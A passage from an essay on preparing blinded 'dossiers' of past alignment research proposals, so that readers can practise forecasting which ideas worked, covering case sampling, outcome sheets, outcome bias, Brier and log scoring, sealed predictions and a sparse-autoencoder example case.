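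The remedy is to start from a list that somebody else made before the outcomes were known, such as all the Alignment Forum posts of one month:

1. Choose the month at random from a period long enough ago for outcomes to be clear.
2. List every post from that month, using the archive pages described earlier.
3. Read only the opening of each post, and keep those that propose something a researcher could try. Do this before looking up what happened to any of them.
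4. Number the remaining posts and draw one with a random number generator.
5. Look up its outcome and check that enough documents survive for a packet.
6. If the case isn't usable, write down why and draw again.

The notes on rejected cases show whether the method has favoured one type of idea. If the preparer keeps rejecting ideas because "nothing happened", the dossiers will again leave out the forgotten ones.

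A month's list still leaves out posts that their authors deleted and ideas that a lab tried and dropped without telling anyone. Several posts may also belong to one research programme and share its outcome. Baig and colleagues had a similar problem with *TASTE*, their test of whether AI models can judge safety proposals. One proposal would have appeared in 40 of their 166 pairs, so they capped every proposal at ten pairs. For a set of a dozen packets, one case from each programme is a sensible limit.

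A purely random draw has the opposite drawback from a list of famous cases, because nearly every packet may be about an idea that nobody followed up. Suppose ten monthly lists contain 240 testable ideas, of which 30 worked, 50 failed when tried, and 160 were forgotten. Only one packet in eight would then be about a success.

The preparer can take a quick look at each idea's outcome and sort the ideas into those three piles. For each packet, the preparer should roll a die to choose the pile, giving each pile an equal chance. If a set of twelve always had four packets of each type, a reader who had learned eleven outcomes could work out the last.

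Readers should know what proportion of the ideas in the series succeed, because people who judge real proposals have some idea of how often proposals work out. Readers also need to convert their probabilities before using them outside the exercise, or they will be too optimistic about ordinary proposals. Suppose a reader gives an idea a 60% chance in a series where a third of the ideas succeed. The documents have raised the odds from 1:2 to 3:2, which triples them. On the original lists, the odds of success start at 1:7, so tripling them gives 3:7, or a 30% chance.

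### Finding out what the reader already knows

The preparer has to learn which cases the reader knows without showing which ones are coming, so the preparer hides the possible cases in a list of forty post titles. Ten titles belong to possible cases, twenty-five come from the same monthly lists but will not be used, and five are made up. For each title, the reader writes what they remember happening to the idea, or leaves a blank.

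The preparer collects the answers without comment, drops every case whose outcome the reader knows even roughly, and waits a few weeks before handing over a packet. Only a quarter of the titles are candidates, and some of those will drop out, so the reader has little reason to think about any one of them during the wait. The preparer uses the invented titles to judge how much weight to give vague answers. A reader who has a "feeling" that two invented ideas failed probably has the same feeling about many real ones.

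Screening lowers the share of successes, though, because people are more likely to have heard of them. Suppose the reader knows 20 of the 30 successes in the example above, 10 of the 50 failures and 5 of the 160 forgotten ideas. Ten successes remain among 205 ideas, so their share falls from 12.5% to about 5%. The remaining successes are also likely to be the more obscure ones. The effect is greatest for experienced readers, who may do better with cases from a neighbouring field. The preparer should recalculate the proportions after screening and give those to the reader.

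### Working alone

Someone without a partner can keep an outcome hidden by not looking it up until they have committed to a verdict. They draw an idea from a monthly list and use a short script to download its comment thread and remove everything posted after the cutoff before displaying any of it. Before reading, they write down what will count as success and where they will look for evidence of it.

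In this version, the person who made the forecast also decides whether it came true, and can be generous. Writing the criteria down first limits this but does not prevent it. Searching for other documents from the period may turn up later titles. Some evenings will end without an answer because nobody checked beforehand that there was one. Two people can do better by preparing packets for each other than by working alone.

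An AI model can also act as the preparer. A model that saw the outcomes in training is unsuitable as a reader, but the preparer is supposed to know them. A model can list a month's posts, find the right versions of papers, keep the log and draft an outcome sheet much faster than a person could.

A model acting as the partner should do this as a separate job that writes the packet to one folder and the outcome sheet to another. A chat window is unsuitable because the model's closing message could reveal the outcome, for example by mentioning "this ambitious but ultimately unsuccessful proposal". A different run, given only the cutoff date, should check the documents for leaks, as in the earlier advice about redaction. Models can also invent sources or misreport real ones, so the reader should open every link on the outcome sheet after giving the verdict.

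A model should not decide which ideas were good. The best one that Baig and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time with experienced researchers about which of two proposals was better, and nearly all the others were close to chance. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The random number generator should still pick the cases, because a model asked for "interesting" ones is likely to suggest the famous ones.

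### The outcome sheet

The preparer writes the outcome sheet before the reader opens the packet. A preparer who has already seen the reader's confident verdict can always find a reason to call it nearly right, or to call it wrong if they dislike the reader. The preparer sends a copy of the sheet to a third person the same day so that the wording can't be changed later.

The sheet should contain:

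- the idea in the words of the original proposal, and the cutoff date
- each later event that bears on it, with a date and a source
- the answers to the fixed questions
- whether the idea worked, failed when someone tried it, or went untested
- what the preparer looked for and did not find
- anything that only insiders knew at the cutoff
- the date of the preparer's last search.

The partner needs to separate failed ideas from untested ones. If a forecast said that a follow-up would show success by the end of 2022, and nobody published one, the forecast was wrong whether the idea failed or was never tested. But a reader who learns that an idea "failed" will look for a flaw in it, and an untested idea may not have one. It may have gone untested because the only person interested in it changed jobs.

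Someone else should check the sheet if the case is at all disputed. The National Institute of Justice's *Developing Effective Methods for Addressing Contextual Bias in Forensic Science* (2018) lists *blind re-examination*, along with the case manager and sequential unmasking, as a way to control bias. In blind re-examination, a second examiner repeats the key judgements without seeing the biasing information.

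The person who checks an outcome sheet should get the sources and the questions, but not the preparer's answers. *Biased and Biasing*, an article on how bias spreads through the legal system, explains why the check has to be blind. In April 2024 an Oregon court excluded evidence that a second firearms examiner had verified a conclusion, because that examiner had known the first one's result.

### What counts as success

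There is no autopsy for a research idea, so the preparer has to rely on less direct evidence:

| Evidence | What it is good for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Replication by another team | Showing whether a result holds up | Few ideas get one, and a failure may come from a different set-up |
| Adoption | Showing that people found the method worth keeping | People also adopt what is convenient or fashionable, and labs don't always say what they use |
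| Later negative results | Finding where a method breaks down | Many stay unpublished, and some test a weak version of the idea |
| Authors' retrospectives | Learning why the work stopped | Authors have hindsight too, and care how the story looks |
| LessWrong's annual review | Seeing how readers rated a post a year or more later | Voters know what happened, and forgotten posts attract little attention |
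| Citations | Measuring attention | Popular topics collect more, and people also cite work to criticise it |
| Expert opinion | Judging whether the work was worth doing | Experts often disagree |

In judging whether a method worked, the preparer should give a careful replication or negative result more weight than anything else in the table. Adoption is the next best evidence, especially if people kept using the method after the excitement had passed. The preparer should set this order before looking at any case and use it for every packet, because otherwise it is too easy to find one measure by which a favourite idea succeeded.

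### Citations reward conformity

Citations are tempting because they are cheap and look objective. Jiang (2026), in *HINDSIGHT*, built an automatic score from them. An AI model proposed 200 research ideas on ten topics, one of which was alignment and safety. Half the time it could search papers from before June 2023, and half the time it had only the name of the topic. Jiang then compared each idea with 27,589 papers published over the next 30 months. Each paper received an impact score:

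h = 0.6 × c + 0.4 × v

Here *c* is the paper's citation count, rescaled so that the most-cited paper in the collection gets 1 and the least-cited gets 0. The term *v* is 1 if the paper appeared at one of seven leading conferences and 0 otherwise. An idea gets the score of the highest-scoring paper that closely resembles it, or zero if no paper does.

The weights heavily favour conference papers. A paper with no citations scores 0.4 if a leading conference accepted it. A paper without that acceptance needs *c* = 0.4/0.6 to score as much, two thirds of the way to the most-cited paper in the collection. The median score for ideas from the model that could search the literature was 0.403, about the same as a barely cited conference paper. Much alignment work appears only on forums and lab websites, so it would be at a serious disadvantage.

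The larger problem is that unusual ideas can score too low. Suppose one proposal in 2023 was a small variation on a popular training method, and another was a strange idea that nobody took up for three years. The variation will probably resemble some conference paper and score at least 0.4, while the strange idea scores zero even if it was more promising.

Jiang acknowledges this "conformity bias" and accepts it as a consequence of measuring whether ideas anticipate real trends. Jiang notes that a zero does not mean an idea was bad, since people may not have pursued it in time.

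Jiang's main finding is that, among ideas from the model that could search the literature, those a second AI model rated as more novel got lower scores, with a correlation of −0.29. But a score that gives zero to anything unlike later papers would produce a negative correlation even if the judge recognised novelty perfectly. Jiang concludes that AI judges overvalue ideas that merely sound new. That may still be true, since some of the ideas were grand and vague.

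Counting how fast citations arrive does not solve the problem. In 2025 a small team posted an experiment on LessWrong that ranked 38 reinforcement learning papers by how quickly they gathered citations in their first 15 months. AI models read descriptions of the methods, without the results, and tried to predict the ranking. None predicted it well, and the team called the measure flawed. The experiment also included only papers with at least 20 citations, so it left out ideas that came to nothing.

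In a dossier, citation counts can help a preparer find follow-up work. They should not decide whether an idea succeeded.

### Experts agree on the easy cases

If citations are too crude, a preparer might ask experts whether an idea was good. *TASTE* is the best evidence on how well that can work for alignment. Agreement between researchers was only 53% before discussion and an estimated 77% on the final set of 92 pairs.

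After the researchers had talked in pairs, their agreement with people outside the pair was 49% across all judgements, slightly lower than before. Agreement improved only among judgements held with strong confidence. For the final set, Baig and colleagues kept only those judgements, and only where the researcher's scores for the two proposals differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. They also added pairs of proposals that answered different questions. The 77% therefore describes cases in which a researcher saw a clear difference and was confident about it.

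The estimate is also rough. For many pairs, no outside researcher had scored both proposals, so the team combined scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where one outsider had scored both, Baig and colleagues found 83% agreement. All the scores came from ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field.

The reasons for disagreement are more useful to a preparer than the percentages. The team used transcripts of the discussions to attribute 23% of disagreements to different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and 21% to different views on how much weight to give importance, tractability and novelty. Misreading accounted for 17%, and ignorance of earlier work for 9%.

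No outcome can settle how much novelty is worth, so the outcome sheet should separate facts from values. It should include a sourced answer to "Did it work?" The preparer can also include a separate entry for "Was it worth doing?" with the opinions of at least two people who judged it independently. If they disagree, the preparer should record the disagreement and leave that question unscored, but keep the case, because dropping disputed cases would leave only easy ones.

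The 77% measures how often the experts agreed with one another. Nobody in the study ran the proposed experiments, so even perfect agreement would not show that the experts were right.

### A good bet can fail

Once the sheet is open, it is hard not to rate the reader's judgment by whether the forecast came true. Baron and Hershey (1988) demonstrated this difficulty in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*. They told twenty students about a 55-year-old man who had to stop working because of pain from a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead.

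The students rated the decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. The physician had known the same things in both versions, and the operation was a reasonable bet. Even if the life expectancy of 70 applied only to survivors, the operation offered an average of 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years, compared with 10 without it.

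This is *outcome bias*. The students knew the probability of death but still thought worse of the decision when it turned out badly. Unlike hindsight bias, this effect does not depend on misjudging that probability.

The original experiment was small, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) replicated its result in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, using the heart case with 692 people who each read only one version. The effect was large (d = 0.77 to 1.1, depending on whether the patient or the physician made the decision). It appeared even among people who said that outcomes should not count (d = 0.64), although that estimate is imprecise.

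Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes can be fair evidence of a decision's quality when the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew. If a lab's project fails, for example, its leaders may have ignored warnings that outsiders never saw. A dossier mostly removes this reason for judging by outcomes, because the preparer knows exactly which documents the reader had. Outcomes also become informative over a series of similar decisions.

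Suppose a reader recommends projects that each have a 20% chance of a very valuable result. Each will probably fail, and five will all fail about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). Twenty would all fail only about 1% of the time, so that outcome would be good reason to doubt the 20% estimate.

Mass General quotes Benjamin Castleman, who edited a 1960 collection of the Boston cases, as writing that a logical and instructive analysis mattered more than the correct diagnosis, and that being wrong did not matter when the answer was almost unattainable. This is a good attitude to take toward one packet, but a reader who took it toward all of them would get no feedback.

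As a safeguard, someone can assess the reader's reasons before anyone opens the outcome sheet. The person who tested the packet for leaks is well placed to do this because they have read the documents but don't know the outcome. They can mark which arguments were sound on the evidence and which important ones the reader missed. The preparer should not do it, because they know the outcome, and people who know that a decision turned out badly tend to judge the reasoning behind it more harshly.

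### Outcomes that change later

An outcome sheet can be accurate when the preparer writes it and wrong two years later. The Russell Museum quotes a doctor who treated a child whose prognosis was so poor that the family decided against further treatment. Seven months later the child was in the very best of health apart from facial palsies. Research ideas that seemed to have failed can also succeed later, sometimes because a method that was useless with weak models works with stronger ones.

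The solution is to attach a date to every answer. Suppose that in the invented case another team tried the method again in 2024, with a better model, and found that it clearly beat self-checking. The sheet would then have these entries:

- "By 31 December 2022: no. One follow-up (November 2021) found no advantage on harder questions."
- "By 30 June 2025: yes. A second team (March 2024) found a clear advantage with a stronger model."
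- "Last search: 20 November 2026. Nobody has yet repeated the 2024 result."

The student gave a 70% chance of success by the end of 2022, so the forecast was still wrong despite the later result. But that result changes the lesson, because it showed that the real problem the student had dismissed was temporary.

The preparer should judge every case at the same intervals after the cutoff, such as two and a half and five years. Someone who chooses the date after seeing the history can make the 2020 proposal count as a failure by stopping in 2022 or as a success by waiting until 2025. If a new result appears after the verdict, the preparer adds a dated line to the sheet and leaves the earlier lines unchanged.

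## What should the reader commit to, and how is it scored?

The dated answers on an outcome sheet are useful only if the reader has committed to a verdict that the preparer can check against them. "Promising, but the experiments are thin" can't be checked because it fits almost any outcome. The verdict also has to be short (one page is enough), or readers will stop bothering after a few packets.

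### The verdict form

Here is how the student in the invented case might have filled in the page:

| Field | The student's entry |
|---|---|
| What I already know | "I've heard of methods like this, but I remember nothing about this proposal." |
| Probabilities | Four numbers, for the statements listed below |
| Decision | "Fund. It deserves six months of one researcher's time, and I'd still say so at a 30% chance of success." |
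| Main reason | "Finding a mistake is usually easier than not making it." |
| Most likely way to fail | "The advantage disappears on harder questions. The experiments used very easy ones, but this probably doesn't matter." |
| What would change my mind | "A rerun on questions that the first model gets wrong half the time. If self-checking did as well there, I'd ignore the idea." |
| What I guessed | "Author A probably worked at a large lab. I have no idea what happened next." |

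The reader fills in the first line before opening the packet. It is for knowledge that stops short of the outcome, such as having heard a talk by a critic of the method. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took a similar precaution in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, when they asked 25 language-processing researchers which of two ideas had done better on benchmarks. Each researcher first said whether they had read about either idea, and the team dropped three of the 225 predictions because the person had read about both. The last line is for suspicions that arose during the reading and what prompted them.

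Besides the forecast, which is the only part scored, the reader chooses whether to fund, join or ignore the idea. "Fund" means that someone should spend six months on the idea, "join" means that the reader would spend their own next six months on it, and "ignore" means neither. The reader also gives the lowest chance of success at which they would make the same choice. Someone who would fund an idea at 20% can sensibly back one that they expect to fail. If the decision looks bad later, this number helps show whether the reader misjudged the chances or put a high value on success.

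The reader should give one main reason for the verdict, because a reader who lists six could take credit for whichever one held up. The reader should also describe the likely way to fail, specifically enough that the prediction could turn out wrong. "It might not scale" is too vague, but a later experiment could confirm the student's entry about harder questions. Finally, the reader should describe an experiment that someone could have run at the cutoff in about a month, and the result that would reverse the verdict. After opening the outcome sheet, the reader can check whether anyone ran that experiment and whether it settled the question.

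### Statements that somebody can settle

A reader might be tempted to predict that an idea "will be influential". Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend a test for such claims that they credit to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. Could a genuine clairvoyant look into the future and say definitively whether it happened? One of the guidelines' examples of a failure is the question of whether an AI will "exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators", because it is unclear how to define such a goal or recognise one. The remedy is to ask several narrower questions. For influence, these might be:

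- By 31 December 2022, at least three teams that include none of the proposal's authors will have published experiments using the method.
- By 31 December 2022, an AI lab will have stated publicly that it used the method on a model it released.
- By 30 June 2025, a survey paper will have given the method a section of its own.

None of them is quite what people mean by influence, but an idea that meets all three has probably had some.

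A statement can include a date and a number and still be imprecise. In 2016 Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly of a cultured animal product for under $100. According to *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, it was unclear near the deadline what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" meant, and an arbiter had to decide.

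For research ideas, the words that most need defining are "published" and "beats". A pair might agree that "published" covers papers, preprints and public posts that report numbers, and that "beats" means doing better on the experimenters' own main measure by more than their margin of error. They also need a rule for follow-ups that disagree, such as using the result from the one with the most test cases. Otherwise one lucky result among ten failures would be enough to score the forecast as true. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide to forecasting questions about AI, calls this a spurious resolution. Its example is a question about deadly incidents in the disputed South China Sea, which could resolve because a battleship accidentally ran over a fishing boat.

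The same guide describes a trap that matters even more for alignment ideas. Someone asked when an AI system would play the game Angry Birds better than people without hard-coded knowledge. Hardly anyone was still working on the problem, so the answer depended on whether somebody with money and skill would take it up, and very little on how hard the game was. Many alignment proposals are in the same position. The reader should therefore forecast separately whether anyone will test the idea and whether it will work. The student's four statements, with their probabilities, could be:

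1. By 31 December 2022, someone will have published a comparison of the method with the obvious simpler alternative. (85%)
2. By 31 December 2022, a published comparison will show the method beating that alternative. (70%)
3. By 31 December 2022, a team that includes none of the proposal's authors will have published results using the method. (60%)
4. By 30 June 2025, a published comparison will show the method beating that alternative. (80%)

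The second statement can come true only if the first does, so dividing the second probability by the first gives the student's confidence in the method, assuming someone tests it. That is 0.70/0.85, or about 82%.

The two partners write these statements once for the whole series, before choosing any case, so that the wording can't hint at an outcome. Paleka and colleagues compare answering a question written after the event to meeting a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because in 2035 the traveller couldn't yet know that it was no. A preparer who asked "Will the lab have resumed the project by 2024?" would similarly reveal that the lab had stopped.

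Readers can add a fifth statement of their own. The person who tested the packet for leaks can check the statement's wording, because they don't know the outcome either. The preparer shouldn't check it, since even a small correction could hint at the outcome. If the statement later turns out to be impossible to settle, it isn't scored.

### Fixing the verdict in time

Readers can't rely on their memory of what they forecast, since students misremembered their own forecasts about Nixon's trips. The simplest remedy is for the reader to email the page to the partner, who replies with the outcome sheet. Both then have a record that the reader gave the verdict before seeing the outcomes.

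This is enough for most pairs. More elaborate methods are for readers who work alone or want to convince strangers. Git, a program that stores successive versions of files in dated *commits*, provides only weak evidence of when something was written, because users can set the dates themselves. When a user who had backdated commits asked the git developers whether this was a bug, Nieder (2018), in *I can do past and feature commits. It is a bug?*, replied that the freedom was intentional. A server can record when it received a commit, which is better evidence, but then people have to trust the server.

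A *hash* lets a reader commit to a verdict in public without showing it to anyone. It is a short string of letters and digits that a program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. In *Dropping hashes*, an explanation for non-specialists, the hash of "This is what a hash looks like." begins 9ca61274, but without the full stop it begins 19e38c49. With a good modern method, nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file, or produce two files with the same hash.

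The reader saves the verdict as a file, calculates its hash and posts the hash somewhere that doesn't allow editing. Later the reader releases the file, and anyone can recalculate the hash and compare it with the posted one. On many computers the command is `shasum -a 512` followed by the file's name. The reader has to keep the exact file, because even an extra space would change the hash.

A very short verdict needs some random characters at the end, as a commenter suggests in the LessWrong thread *Is there a convenient way to make sealed predictions*. A file containing only four whole-number percentages has about 104 million possible versions (101⁴), and a laptop could hash them all in minutes to find the one that matches the verdict's hash.

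The choice of hash function also matters. George recounts in *Sealed Predictions* that a LessWrong user sealed a prediction with SHA-1 in January 2011. According to *Easy Cryptographic Timestamping of Files*, it has been practical since 2017 to make two files with the same SHA-1 hash. Kelsey and Kohno (2006) had already warned in *Herding Hash Functions and the Nostradamus Attack* that a hash function with this weakness cannot in general prove that someone knew a secret. SHA-256 and SHA-512 don't have this weakness.

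A hash on the reader's own blog is weak evidence, because the reader could change the post or its date. Independent timestamps avoid this problem. OpenTimestamps' *A timestamping proof standard* describes a free service that ties a file's hash to the public record of Bitcoin transactions. In *Time for Trusted Timestamping* (2024), Starling Lab generally prefers a signature from a reputable timestamping company, unless the user needs to avoid trusting anyone.

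| Method | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Message to the partner | The partner had this text before releasing the outcome sheet | Strangers have to trust both people |
| Sealed letter to oneself | The date of the postmark | The sender could have posted the envelope unsealed and filled it later |
| Repository commit | The text and its later changes | The owner can choose the date |
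| Published hash | The text existed when the hash appeared | The reader may have posted several hashes and revealed only the best verdict |
| Independent timestamp | The same, without trusting a website's dates | The reader may have stamped several verdicts |

An early enough timestamp on a forecast about next year shows that the forecaster didn't know the result. A timestamp can't show this for a dossier, because the outcome was public long before the reader began. Even a perfect timestamp on the student's verdict would show only that the page existed by a certain evening, and the student could have looked up the answer that afternoon. The partner's message provides nearly all the protection available, and the rest depends on honesty.

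### Two scores

Let *p* be the probability that the reader gave to a statement, and let *o* be 1 if it came true and 0 if it didn't. The *Brier score* is the squared gap between them:

Brier = (*p* − *o*)²

The *logarithmic score* depends on the probability that the reader gave to what happened:

Log = −ln(*p*) if the statement came true, and −ln(1 − *p*) if it didn't

In both, lower is better and zero is perfect.

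| Probability given | Brier, came true | Brier, didn't | Log, came true | Log, didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

The student's 70% for the second statement therefore gets a Brier score of 0.49. The first statement came true in November 2021, so the student's 85% for it gets 0.02.

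Published scores come in several versions. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) reports that the two big forecasting sites use different rules, with Good Judgment Open using the Brier score and Metaculus the logarithmic score. It also notes that some authors reverse the scale so that higher is better. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) add up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for every possible answer, which makes the score for a yes-or-no question twice what it would be if only one answer were counted.

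Their version also handles questions with three answers, such as whether a football match ends in a win, draw or loss. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes a tournament in which members of the University of York's mathematics department forecast these results. The student's first two forecasts amount to 70% for "worked", 15% for "failed" and 15% for "untested". The idea failed, so the score is 0.70² + 0.85² + 0.15² = 1.24. Giving each answer a probability of one third would have scored 0.67.

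### Why honesty pays

Scoring the plain gap between *p* and *o*, without squaring it, would reward exaggeration. Suppose a reader believes that a statement has a 70% chance of coming true. Saying 70% gives an average gap of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while saying 100% gives only 0.30. The teaching note *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the best answer under this score is always 0% or 100%, unless the reader puts the chance at exactly 50%.

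Squaring the gap fixes this. If the reader believes *b* and says *p*, the Brier score they should expect is

*b*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *b*)*p*² = (*p* − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*)

The second part doesn't depend on the probability the reader states, and the first is smallest when *p* equals *b*. A reader who believes the probability is 70% has an expected score of 0.21 if they state 70%, 0.25 if they state 90% and 0.30 if they state 100%.

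The expected logarithmic score, −*b* ln(*p*) − (1 − *b*) ln(1 − *p*), also reaches its minimum only at *p* = *b*. For a belief of 70%, it is 0.61 for saying 70% and 0.76 for saying 90%. A score is strictly proper if reporting your true belief is the only way to get the best expected score. Gneiting and Raftery class scores like the *hit rate*, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, as proper but not strictly proper. Readers can't improve their expected hit rate by misreporting their beliefs, but someone who believes 51% can say 99% without lowering it.

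This scoring assumes that readers want a good average score. A reader trying to finish first among five colleagues has a reason to gamble on extreme answers, so it is better not to make the exercise a contest.

With few packets, the Brier score is the safer choice because a single mistake can dominate the logarithmic score. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* notes that raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% improves the logarithmic score by only 0.009 if the forecaster is right and worsens it by 2.3 if they are wrong. Over twenty packets, one miss at 99% worsens a reader's average logarithmic score by 0.23, while the worst possible miss worsens the average Brier score by 0.05.

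### Better than what?

If only 5% of the ideas in a series work, a person who writes 5% every time without opening a packet will get an average Brier score of 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05. A reader who averages 0.10 has done worse than that, even though 0.10 is better than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50%.

Pastcasting handles this by comparing players with the crowd that forecast the same question at the time. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023) likewise defines forecasting skill as consistently strong *relative* performance across many questions. No crowd gave probabilities for most alignment ideas, so the partners need a substitute.

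The easiest baseline is the base rate in the sample. The preparer counts how often each fixed statement came true among the candidate ideas, adjusts for the way the series draws its cases, and tells the reader the result. Suppose a third of the ideas in a series beat the simpler alternative by the first end date. A forecast of 33% every time would then score about 0.22 on average. In the student's case it would have scored 0.11, which is 0.38 better than the student. Since the reader also knows the base rate, any consistent advantage over it should come from reading the documents.

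Opinions written at the time are closer to a real crowd's forecast. Two people who don't know the outcome can each turn a written opinion into a probability. If a newsletter author wrote, "I like this, but I'd guess self-checking gets most of the benefit," one person might estimate the author's probability at 45% and the other at 35%, for an average of 40%. This baseline is rough because the author never answered the exact question and may have been polite in public.

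The reader will have seen these opinions by the end of the packet and could copy them. A reader who gives probabilities both before and after opening the folder of opinions gets two scores. The first score is the better test of the reader's own judgement, and comparing it with the second shows whether the opinions helped.

Several colleagues who read the same packet can also serve as a small crowd. *The forecasting proficiency test* describes *proxy scoring*, which scores forecasters before the outcome is known by how close they come to a group's combined forecast. With dossiers the outcome is already known, so it is better to score everyone against it and then compare each reader with the others' average.

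Whichever baseline the partners choose, they should subtract its score from the reader's and report the difference without rescaling it. Weather forecasters often divide the difference by the largest possible improvement, so that 0 matches the baseline and 1 is perfect. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such ratios are generally not proper, even when the underlying score is. With the Brier score, the advantage of misstating one's probabilities becomes negligible over many independent forecasts, but a dozen packets are too few to rely on that.

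### How little a few packets show

Suppose a reader completes 20 packets and counts how many times they were on the right side of 50% about the main statement. For someone with a true hit rate of *h* over *n* packets, the standard error, which measures how far luck typically moves the result, is

√(*h*(1 − *h*)/*n*)

With *h* = 0.5 and *n* = 20, the standard error is 0.11, or 11 percentage points. A reader who gets 13 out of 20 right has a hit rate of 65%, but someone flipping a coin would do at least that well about 13% of the time.

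To tell a true 65% from 50% reliably takes about 85 packets. "Reliably" here means mistaking a coin-flipper for someone with a different hit rate only 5% of the time, and recognising a real 65% reader 80% of the time. The usual approximation is

*n* = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.65 × 0.35)) / 0.15]² ≈ 85

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, the 0.84 from the 80% power, and the 0.15 is the difference between the 65% and 50% hit rates. A reader with a true hit rate of 75% would need only 29 packets, and one with 60% would need 194. At 20 packets a year, 85 packets would take more than four years, and the reader will have changed by then. A 50% hit rate is the right comparison only if about half the ideas succeed. If a third succeed, a reader who always predicts failure will be right 67% of the time.

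Using probabilities helps less than one might hope. A reader who always says 70% and is right 70% of the time gets an average Brier score of 0.21, which is 0.04 better than always saying 50%. But over 20 packets, the standard error of that average is also about 0.04.

Statements in the same packet tend to succeed or fail together, so 20 packets of four statements provide fewer than 80 independent tests. If the results for *k* statements in a packet have an average correlation of *r*, the equivalent number of independent tests is roughly the total number of statements divided by 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*. With four statements per packet and a correlation of 0.5, the 80 results are equivalent to about 32 independent tests.

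People who run forecasting tournaments report similar numbers. *The forecasting proficiency test*, whose author took part in the original Good Judgment Project, says it takes around 100 different questions to separate consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones, and that the project needed nine months to do so. In the simulation in *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, even 100 questions produced a statistically significant result less than half the time when the difference in skill was fairly large. AI forecasters can avoid the problem by answering far more questions. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* lists 1,515 yes-or-no questions in FutureSearch's benchmark, enough to reduce the standard error of a hit rate to 1.3 percentage points.

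Small samples are a problem in published research on this skill too. The experts in Wen and colleagues' study judged 45 pairs of ideas, and their majority vote was right on 22, or 48.9%. The team's AI system was right on 29, or 64.4%. The difference, which the team describes as large, is seven pairs, and each percentage has a standard error of about seven points. The system's 77% accuracy on all 1,585 test pairs is much stronger evidence that it can do the task.

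Wen and colleagues also report 60% for the best expert on each topic, as a ceiling on human performance, but they chose those experts by their scores on the same pairs. If five people flipped coins for nine pairs, the average number per topic, the best of the five would get 69% right on average. Real experts tend to agree with one another, so luck raises the top score less, but the 60% is still not evidence of skill. Treating the top score in a group that works through dossiers as evidence of skill would be the same mistake.

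### Learning from the reasons

A reader with 20 packets has a noisy score, a main reason, a predicted way to fail and a proposed experiment for each. The reasons, predictions and experiments are more useful than the average score because they can show what went wrong. The reader compares each of these with the outcome sheet and marks it as right, wrong or still unknown.

The most useful cases are those where the forecast is accurate but the reason is wrong, or the reverse. Suppose another student had given the method a 20% chance because they thought it would cost too much to run. That forecast would have scored well, at 0.04, but cost had nothing to do with the failure. The first student's forecast scored badly, even though they had named the right problem on the form. The second student should be wary of the good score, and the first needs to work out why they set a correct worry aside.

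Mistakes that recur across packets matter more than any one case. Wen and colleagues found that mathematical complexity often misled experts into favouring the more mathematical of two ideas when the simpler one worked better. A reader can check for this habit by noting on each form, before the verdict, whether the proposal contains impressive mathematics, and later comparing the forecasts for those ideas with the results. The reader can do the same for famous labs, very confident authors or anything else that might sway them.

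These tallies are as noisy as the scores, and someone who searches 20 forms for a pattern will find one. The reader should write down the suspected habit and test it on the next packets. For example, if the reader noted on three forms that the test questions were easy but then dismissed the concern, they can add this question to the form: "How hard were the test questions, and what would I forecast if they were twice as hard?" After ten more packets, the reader can check whether answering it ever changed a probability, and whether the change was in the right direction.

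## What does a complete dossier look like?

This case is about sparse autoencoders, a method for splitting a neural network's internal activity into parts that people can understand. The reader has to decide whether the method was worth pursuing as of the cutoff date, 31 December 2022. Anyone who doesn't know how the method turned out can try the case by stopping at the verdict form and writing down three probabilities.

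### The idea

A neural network processes information as long lists of numbers, and researchers call each position in a list a neuron. They would like each neuron to stand for one thing, such as a dog's snout or German text, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is *superposition*. The network has more things to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each thing, or *feature*, with its own combination of neurons, and the combinations overlap. This causes little confusion as long as only a few features are present at once. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network meant to undo the overlap. It converts the list of numbers into a much longer list, then rebuilds the original from it. It is trained to rebuild the original accurately while keeping almost all the entries in the longer list at zero. Researchers hope each entry in the longer list will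 stand for a single feature.

### The packet

Document 1, *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), set out the problem. In it, Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained tiny networks on invented data and showed that superposition occurs in them. When features were rare enough, for example, a network could fit five features into two dimensions. The paper suggests training networks that have no superposition, finding the features after training, or combining the two. It describes the second approach as a major engineering challenge in a large model, which would have millions of neurons and billions of words to process. It ends with comments from researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI who had replicated its basic experiments.

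The paper's web page is dated 14 September 2022, but its text has changed since, so the packet uses the arXiv copy from the same month. This copy lacks some comments that were probably public by December, including one about training toy networks without superposition. A Wayback Machine capture from December would be better if one exists.

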